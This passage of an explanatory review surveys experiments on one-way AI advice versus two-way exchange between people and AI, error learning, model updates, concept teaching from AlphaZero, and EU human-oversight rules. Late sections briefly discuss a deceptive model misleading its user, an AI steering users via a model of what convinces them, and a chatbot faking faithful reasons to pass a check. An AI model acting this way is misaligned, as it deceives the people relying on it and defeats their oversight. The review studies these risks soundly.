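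The first term covers cases where the first doctor and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second doctor chooses the correct answer. The formula gives 87% with the MRI figures and 64% with the ECG figures. The ECG result is lower because the second doctor is right only 54% of the time and often overrules a more accurate AI.

*Beyond AI advice* makes the same comparison on a larger scale, using more than 41,000 existing judgments by 1,229 people in ten datasets. Letting a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI was more accurate than one-way advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, people who received its advice adopted it 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. Advised people did better when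 the AI disagreed and was wrong, rejecting its answer 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the second person. Using a second person was more accurate overall because the AI was right in most disagreements.

This arrangement needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so part of its advantage may come from the extra person rather than from hiding the AI's answer.

Changing the content of a one-way message can also affect people's accuracy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people in total, asking them which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements. It did not improve with a single AI consultant arguing for one statement (51.3% before,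 48.8% after).

Both arrangements are one-directional. The debaters never learned what the reader believed, and the consultant had to defend the statement the experimenters assigned it, so no objection could change its answer. The AI's accuracy did not affect the result, because the experimenters had it argue for the false statement as often as the true one. An ordinary advisor tries to be right, so the result applies more to supervising an AI that may mislead people than to everyday advice.

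### One-way advice against guiding the AI

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying the direction of information. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they restocked a product over many periods. They earned money on each unit sold, paid to store leftovers, and sometimes waited for orders that never arrived. Their score was their profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand with nothing left over. Each participant played with up to three products, each under a different arrangement.

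| Arrangement | Who places the order | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula alone | Formula | 0.376 |
| Language model that sees the formula's advice | Language model | 0.482 |
| Mode A: formula advises the person | Person | 0.466 |
| Mode B: formula and language model advise the person | Person | 0.534 |
| Mode C: person guides the language model | Language model | 0.464 |

Modes A and B are one-directional. In mode C, the person could send the language model written guidance every four periods, so mode C passes the influence test. However, it isn't bi-directional, because the language model makes the decision.

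Mode B clearly beat mode C, so the nearest thing to a comparison of one-directional with bi-directional work favours one-way advice. But although participants in mode C could inform the AI, they did not control the orders and could intervene only a quarter as often. This mattered when deliveries went missing, because the language model sometimes kept counting lost orders as incoming stock, and participants in mode B could immediately order more. Baek and colleagues accept that a stronger model or more frequent guidance could narrow the gap or reverse it.

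They also report complementarity, since mode B outscored both the language model alone and mode A. This shows that a person with two advisors can beat both a person with one and the better advisor alone. However, participants in mode A already had the formula's advice, so the result doesn't show how well people would have done unaided.

An average like this can also hide a lack of real teamwork. If weak players copied the language model and strong players ignored it, the average could beat both benchmarks without anybody doing better than the higher of their own score and the model's. Baek and colleagues could not check this person by person, because nobody played the same product both with and without the language model. They compared distributions instead. For any score t, let F_a(t) be the share of people for whom the better of those two scores is at most t, and F_b(t) the share who score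 at most t with the model's help. Then

share of people who gain ≥ the largest value of F_a(t) − F_b(t)

For example, if 70% of people would score at most 0.5 by the better of the two routes, but only 30% score that low with help, at least 40% must have gained from the help. The estimated minimum share of people who gained was 60%, 30% and 36% for the three products. This is good evidence that some people combined their judgment with the model's. But others must have done worse with help, since the average gain per person was clearly positive for only one product.

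The best arrangement varied even in tests without people. Baek and colleagues tried two arrangements across 1,320 test cases, some simulated and some based on real sales. In one, the language model forecast demand and the formula used that forecast to place the order. In the other, the language model made the final decision after seeing the formula's recommendation. Letting the formula place the order worked better when deliveries were predictable, but letting the language model decide worked much better when orders could vanish (0.385 against 0.218), because the formula could not detect lost orders.

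### One-way advice against deliberation

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared one-way advice with a system designed for full collaboration. The 153 participants, who had all been admitted to an American graduate programme, predicted whether other applicants would get in. One group worked alone. A second group answered, saw the AI's prediction and how much each part of the application, such as grades, counted towards it, and answered again. The third group first said how much each part should count, then saw the AI's assessment of each part and could discuss any differences in a chat.

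A language model held the conversation, but a separate prediction model supplied the AI's opinions. The AI revised its opinion of each part with the formula

new opinion = [(1 − U) × AI's opinion + S × person's opinion] / (1 − U + S)

where U is the AI's uncertainty and S is a rating of how strong the person's argument was. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add 20 points to the chance of admission and the person thinks they add 5. If U is 0.4 and S is 0.3, the AI moves to 15. A stronger argument would move it further.

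| | One-way advice | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 65% | 47% |
| Went against the AI when it was right | 29% | 32% |
| Median weight of advice | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who deliberated with the AI were significantly more accurate than those who received one-way advice, which makes this experiment the best direct evidence for fuller exchange between people and AI. They were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. They also trusted the AI less than those who received advice, perhaps because they found more of its faults. The prediction model favoured American applicants over Asian ones, and 15 of the 48 people who deliberated noticed this.

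The low weight of advice suggests that many of these decisions were not fully collaborative in practice. The AI revised its predictions, but the typical participant hardly moved towards its original one, and at least a quarter didn't move at all. Participants also disagreed about the AI's revisions. Some thought it gave way too easily, and 13 said they were unsure why or how its predictions had changed.

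Participants lost little by ignoring the AI, because Ma and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard cases on which it was right only half the time. If people followed and rejected a better AI at the rates in the table, deliberation would lose its lead over one-way advice once the AI was right about 86% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, one-way advice would give 67.4% correct decisions and deliberation 66.5%, both far worse than the AI alone. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, so these figures are not a forecast, but they show that a method that mainly helps people resist bad advice is less useful when the AI gives less of it.

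### Two-way exchange with the doctor or the AI going first

No trial appears to have compared the bi-directional and fully collaborative models with each other. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that allowed both, and varied only whether the doctor or the AI gave an opinion first. The trial ran in the winter of 2024–25 with 70 American doctors, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour.

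The system was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It produced its own diagnoses, compared them with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both sets. The doctor could then question it or object before giving a final answer. A session could therefore be bi-directional, or fully collaborative if both the doctor and the AI revised their answers. The 27 doctors in one group saw the AI's analysis before forming their own. The 43 in the other answered first, using resources such as Google and medical reference sites, and then gave the AI their answers.

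Other doctors, who didn't know where each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups significantly outperformed doctors with ordinary resources, but neither outperformed the AI, so the trial found no complementarity. The 3-point difference between the two groups was not significant, though the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. This agrees with the MRI and ECG results, although the doctors in those studies could not reply to their AI.

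Going second also affected the AI. Everett and colleagues had told it to form an independent opinion, but the doctor's diagnoses seem to have influenced it. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is of little use for catching mistakes. A designer could avoid this by having the AI complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's, even if the doctor sees the AI's analysis only after giving their own.

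Many doctors made little use of the conversation. A third of those who answered first, and 11% of the others, sent the AI nothing beyond what the experiment required. All 14 doctors who answered first and sent nothing extra still changed their answers after reading the AI's analysis. For them, the useful part of the system may have been close to one-way advice.

An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues found no significant benefit from giving doctors an ordinary chatbot for the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to the structured exchange, because the AI alone scored about as well in both trials. That is plausible, but the doctors in the later trial were also more used to chatbots. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Separating the two explanations would require a trial that randomly assigned doctors to the ordinary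 chatbot or the structured one.

### Time, private information and the benchmark

Extra time could explain some of the gains from interaction. People who deliberated about admissions spent seven times as long on each decision as people who received advice, and they had to break their judgment into parts before they saw the AI's. Either might have helped without any AI. The doctors who answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial also got a second look at each case, which might have slightly improved their answers even without the AI. A fair comparison would need a group who spent the same time reviewing their own reasoning.

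A more basic problem is that the participants had few private facts to pass on. The doctors pasted the whole written case into the AI. In the inventory game, the person and the language model had the same sales history and product description, and the admissions model already had the applicant's profile. People could contribute experience and judgment, but nothing like the bedside sign in the running example. These experiments therefore don't test the main reason for letting a person inform an AI, which is that the person may have facts the AI lacks. Bean and colleagues' participants had such facts, but no group received one-way advice for comparison.

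Responsibility can change along with the exchange of information, as it did in mode C of the inventory game. Liu and Wu (2026) varied responsibility in a randomised experiment with 96 hospital physicians, comparing full, equal and changing allocations with a control group. They concluded that the changing allocation may help hospitals use AI more fully without making diagnoses worse. This result concerns who answers for a decision, so it doesn't favour any of the three models of exchange, but it suggests that experiments comparing those models should hold responsibility fixed.

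The choice of benchmark also affects which arrangement appears to succeed. Everett and colleagues' system improved on ordinary practice but did not beat the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity relative to a task, a set of cases and a way of interacting, so a team may achieve it under one arrangement but not under another. The MRI readers, for example, beat the AI when they saw its answer first but did worse than the AI when they answered first.

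Heydari points out that the way people work with AI can also affect their later abilities. In a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better while they had it but, once it was taken away, did worse than students who had never used it. A tutoring interface that used the same model and guidance from teachers largely prevented this harm. None of the comparisons of advice and exchange described above followed people long enough to detect such an effect.

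The bird experiment by Gomez and colleagues suggests a way to isolate the effect of the direction of information. People's descriptions did not affect the AI's answers in that experiment, so adding a group whose descriptions did affect them would show how much the information itself helped. In a medical version, every doctor would examine the patient and enter the bedside sign, but the AI would use it for only half of the doctors, chosen at random. Because all the doctors would do the same work, spend about the same time and make the final decision, any difference in accuracy between the two groups would come from whether the AI could use what the doctors knew. To test full collaboration, the experiment could include another group in which the doctor and the AI responded to each other's reasons before the doctor decided. The other groups would get the same extra time to reconsider.

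## What each model requires the person to understand

How well a doctor can use an AI's help depends partly on what she understands about the AI. This understanding can be of at least five kinds, and she may have any one without the others.

| What she understands | What she might know in the running example |
|---|---|
| Reliability: how often the AI is right, and on which cases | It does well on most patients but badly on those with few past records |
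| Evidence: what information it uses | It has the lab result and the old records, but not the bedside sign |
| Reasons: why it gave this output | It multiplied the odds by 6 for the lab result and by 1.5 for the record pattern |
| Response: how it reacts to a correction | It doubles its odds when she reports the sign, but doesn't move if she only says "I disagree" |
| View of the user: what it takes her to know or want | It assumes that she has seen the lab result, so it leaves that out of its summary |

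The AI's picture of its user is easy to overlook. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) reviewed systems that try to improve a person's grasp of a task, and found that all of them assume the AI's picture of that person is accurate. A wrong picture can spoil an otherwise good exchange. In the earlier hospital-stay example, if the AI thought the doctor had assumed 3 days for surgery when she had assumed 2, it would answer 9 days instead of the correct 10. She could correct this only if she knew what the AI had assumed about her.

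### What each model calls for

In the one-directional model, the doctor mainly needs to know how reliable the AI is and what evidence it used. She has to decide whether to follow the AI and judge how much its estimate repeats her own, without being able to ask it questions. She doesn't need to know how it responds to corrections, because it receives none. Often she doesn't need to know its reasons either. Punzi and colleagues describe the goal of human oversight as identifying a machine's failures, not diagnosing them.

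Shared evidence is an exception. To avoid counting the lab result twice, she needs to know how much it contributed to the AI's estimate of 50%, which means knowing part of the AI's reasons. A sufficiently detailed record of the AI's reliability could replace those reasons. If she knew that two-thirds of patients with both an AI estimate of 50% and the bedside sign turn out to be sick, she could go straight to 67% without knowing how the AI arrived at its estimate. But only 27 in every 1,000 of her patients have both, so she would have to follow up about 3,000 patients to estimate that proportion to within ten percentage points.

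In the bi-directional model, she needs to know what evidence the AI has to decide what to send it. She also needs to know how it responds to messages. Otherwise, she can't tell whether it moved to 67% because of the sign or because she sounded sure. She needs to know its reasons only if she wants to correct them.

In full collaboration, the person also has to work out who should give way when she and the AI disagree, which depends on how reliable each is on that kind of case. If they exchange reasons, she has to follow the AI's. The AI's view of her also matters more than in a single exchange, since it can affect what the AI mentions and leaves out in every round.

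### Knowing which cases the AI gets wrong

Suppose that an AI is right in 97% of easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and in 62% of the rest. It is then right 90% of the time overall. A person is right in 80% of both. If she knows only the averages, her best choice is to follow the AI every time and be right in 90% of cases. If she also knows which cases are hard for the AI, she can override it in those and follow it in the others:

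0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 80% = 93.6%

She has to recognise the hard cases fairly well to benefit. Let h be the share of hard cases in which she overrides the AI, and e the share of easy ones. Then, in percentage points,

accuracy = 90 + 3.6h − 13.6e

Even if she spots every hard case, she is less accurate than the AI alone if she also overrides it in more than 26% of the easy cases. Knowing only that the AI sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help her, because overriding it at random lowers her accuracy. If the AI's accuracy on the hard cases rose to 80% or more, she would no longer gain by replacing its answers with her own in those cases, though she might still gain by combining her evidence with the AI's.

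In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn when an AI makes mistakes. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A player earned 4 cents for accepting a correct judgment, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for having a computer work out the answer instead. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so on average a player who accepted every judgment would earn nothing, while one who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would earn 3.2 cents per object. Players could not learn to judge the objects on their own, so they could score well only by learning when to trust Marvin.

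Players gradually improved. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on every small circle. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those too. After another mistake on a red one, she realised that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

Players scored higher when they could describe Marvin's errors with one simple condition, such as "red and square", than when they needed two. They also did better when the condition predicted the errors reliably, and generally worse when the objects had more visible features. Errors can look random when they depend on something the AI uses but the person cannot see. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that an AI's errors depend on gaps in old records will see it fail on patients who look just like those it gets right.

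The game probably makes learning look easier than it is. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, and players learned the result of each decision immediately. A doctor may wait months for a result, and a parole board that denies release never finds out what the prisoner would have done. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that researchers have done little to compare how different patterns of AI error affect teams.

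### When a better AI makes the team worse

An update to an AI can make a person's knowledge of its errors out of date. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has learned that she can trust a readmission predictor on elderly patients. Its developer replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but whose errors are among elderly patients. The doctor still trusts its predictions for them.

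The earlier numbers show how an update can improve the AI but harm the team. The table compares two invented updates that both raise the AI's accuracy from 90% to 92.4%. After each update, the person keeps overriding the AI in the cases that used to be hard for it.

| | AI on formerly easy cases | AI on formerly hard cases | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 97% | 62% | 90.0% | 93.6% |
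| Errors stay in the same places | 97% | 74% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| Errors move | 91% | 98% | 92.4% | 88.8% |

Bansal and colleagues tested this with Marvin. Halfway through 150 objects, they raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it did, they scored lower than players whose AI had not improved. Their performance later settled again, so a better AI might make up for the disruption over a longer period.

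The researchers measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Researchers trained pairs of models to predict rearrest, loan default and death in hospital, using 200 examples for the old version and 5,000 for the new one. Compatibility between the versions ranged from 40% to 76%. At 40%, a user who had correctly learned to trust the old version in certain cases would find the new one wrong in most of them. Ordinary updates may change less, since developers seldom start with so little data.

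Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version to minimise

ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

so that a new error costs more than an old one. A moderate λ made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could come at a real cost. This method does not require an interpretable model, because it uses only the old version's answers.

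### Teaching people where an AI fails

Developers can describe an AI's errors to people instead of leaving them to discover the errors themselves. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, who each judged 30 items to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. A simulated AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items but on only 3 of 10 items from two difficult groups, such as two similar kinds of woodpecker. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and others also saw a warning on each difficult item that gave the AI's accuracy on items of that type.

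People with the warnings were significantly more accurate than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people were already right about 90% of the time. They outperformed both the AI alone and people alone only on birds. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher on any task than that of people who saw the AI's answers without warnings, so the evidence that the warnings themselves helped is fairly weak.

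The warnings helped most clearly on one pair of woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people without AI. The warnings removed that harm. Cabrera and colleagues also found signs that people relied on the AI more for items without a warning.

On reviews, the warnings didn't help people with the difficult items, even though they contained enough information to help. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right about a type of review only 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer will be right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on every flagged review and accepted the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI. Telling them what to do, as well as how often the AI failed, may have helped.

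Someone also has to find the groups of cases on which an AI does badly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their program compares people's answers with the AI's and records when people rely on it. It then searches for groups of similar cases in which people would do better to rely on the AI more, or less. A language model describes each group, for example as driving on a clear, uncongested highway at night. New users then take a short course. For each group, they try an example, learn whether they and the AI were right, and read a rule about when to use the AI's answer.

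The researchers tried the course on two tasks: deciding whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. In some versions of the experiment, the screen also showed recommendations to use or ignore the AI's answer in particular cases.

| Arrangement | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
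| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the course | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after the course, with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, with recommendations but no course | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The course significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights, where people and the AI were about equally good, but had no effect on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants at the exam questions and that its explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people already had some warning of its errors. Recommendations without the course may have made people worse at the exam questions, though the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

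Everyone who used the AI in these experiments, with or without the course, first saw a card describing its inputs, its training data and its accuracy on various kinds of case. Mozannar and colleagues call this the bare minimum that people should know. But some of the card's facts were hard to use. For example, it listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four. People could not count the lights to see which figure applied, because their task was to decide whether a blurred image contained any.

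*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* argues that people need to analyse an AI's behaviour as well as understand the underlying technology. It reports that, in a large online study of a cooperative game, players who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities. This fits the work on error descriptions, which told people what the AI tended to do but not why.

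### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

A person can also learn some of what the AI has learned. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games and plays better than any person.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared the lines of play AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones it had considered, and looked for patterns in the numbers that distinguished the two, treating each pattern as a possible concept. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and measuring whether this version then chose better moves in new positions. They considered a concept novel if patterns from AlphaZero's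 games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on several concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, which came without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
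| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop.

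Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group, and the grandmasters may have improved partly because the first puzzles had taught them to look for strange moves. Still, it is encouraging that people could learn from a black box without anyone putting its ideas into words, since the masters who lost to Thompson's endgame program had to find such ideas for themselves.

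This kind of teaching improves the person's own judgment, but not her ability to tell when the AI is wrong. It also increases the overlap between her information and the AI's. A doctor who learned to spot the record pattern herself would reach 67% without the AI, so its estimate would add nothing. If she still treated that estimate as independent, she would double-count more information than before.

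Some of what a strong program has learned may be hard to express in human terms. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented familiar concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

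### Learning about a model by talking to it

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a language model should help people understand it, much as a good teacher would. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers open up a model and examine its parts. Agentic interpretability, as they define it, has three features:

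- The model offers help without waiting for the right question.
- Understanding builds up over a conversation of several turns.
- The model forms a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help the user form a better picture of the model.

For example, the doctor's AI might infer from her questions that she is new to the hospital. It could then explain, unprompted, that the pattern it found in the records partly reflects how the hospital codes admissions. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk, work out which ideas a player was almost ready to grasp, and design puzzles to teach those ideas.

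The proposal depends on the model's cooperation. Kim and colleagues accept that a deceptive model could mislead its user, and that a conversation may miss important behaviour even when the model is honest. They therefore think inspective methods are better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internal workings. Researchers could then compare its answers about itself with the changes they made, but a doctor in a clinic could not make this comparison.

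Such conversations are also hard to evaluate, because each user's replies shape what the model says next, so no two conversations are alike. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people where appropriate, while still measuring results on real tasks. The medical chatbot study by Bean and colleagues gives a reason for caution, since results with simulated patients were poor predictors of how real people would do.

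The paper reports no experiments, and some earlier results suggest that the approach could backfire. He and Aishwarya found that people over-relied on an AI even more when a language model made its explanations more fluent. Li and Yin modeled how people respond to explanations and used that model to steer people's decisions. An AI with a model of what its user finds convincing could do the same, whether or not anyone intended it. A good test would have users predict what the AI will do in new cases, not just ask whether they feel they understand it.

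### Does fuller collaboration require more understanding?

People seem to need a better understanding of an AI when they work with it as a partner than when they only receive its advice. The best argument for this is that people cannot correct reasons they cannot follow. The pathologist who built up PEIRS could repair a faulty rule because she could read it. With a black box, she could only have said that its conclusion was wrong. In a two-way exchange, people also need to know how the AI responds to corrections and what it assumes about them, which matters little when it only displays a number.

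The one-directional model requires the person to know more in advance. A doctor who sees only "50%" must already know what the number is based on and on which patients the AI fails, whereas in a conversation she could ask. Rudin's argument for interpretable models was mainly about one-way risk scores, where defendants and judges could not ask questions.

Being able to ask an AI questions only partly makes up for a lack of prior knowledge. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study could have asked the chatbots anything, but many did not know which facts or questions mattered. The answers also have to be accurate, and an AI can describe its general limits wrongly, just as it can invent reasons for a particular answer.

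The agreement protocols of Collina and colleagues are a stronger counterexample because they work even when the AI is a black box. Conversation calibration requires the person to learn from many past outcomes how to respond to the AI's numbers, but the person does not need to understand how the AI produces them.

How much the doctor needs to understand therefore depends more on what she and the AI exchange than on how many messages they send. To exchange facts, she needs to know which facts the AI lacks and whether it uses new ones properly. A black box with a field for the bedside sign could meet that need if its developers had tested it well. To exchange numbers, she needs experience of how the AI's numbers relate to outcomes. Of the three exchanges, only an exchange of reasons requires her to follow the AI's reasoning, though one-way advice can also require this if she has to separate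 the AI's evidence from her own.

When reasons matter, the stated reasons must be the ones that affect the output, or correcting them will achieve nothing. The doctor can partly check this without seeing inside the AI. If the AI really multiplied the odds by 1.5 for the record pattern, telling it to ignore the pattern should lower its estimate from 50% to 40%. If the estimate stays at 50%, either the stated reason was not the real one or the AI did not apply her correction. A chatbot could also pass this check by adjusting its answer to match its stated reason, so passing is weaker evidence than failing.

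### What EU law requires overseers to understand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and monitor how the systems operate, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override or disregard it, and stop the system.

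Understanding an AI's capacities and limitations largely means understanding how reliable it is. Interpreting an output correctly may also require some knowledge of the AI's evidence or reasons, but Article 14 does not require the model to be interpretable. It also does not expressly require overseers to understand how a system responds to corrections or what the system assumes about them. Article 14 suits a person who supervises a system's outputs better than one who reaches decisions with the system through conversation.

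*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can't tell from a manual listing an AI's weaknesses whether a tired doctor will remember them. The experiments on onboarding suggest testing overseers more directly, by giving them past cases and checking whether they override the AI in the right ones.

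These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for systems built into regulated products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. A program that scored prisoners for parole would probably fall under the 2027 date, and a diagnostic AI that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the 2028 date.
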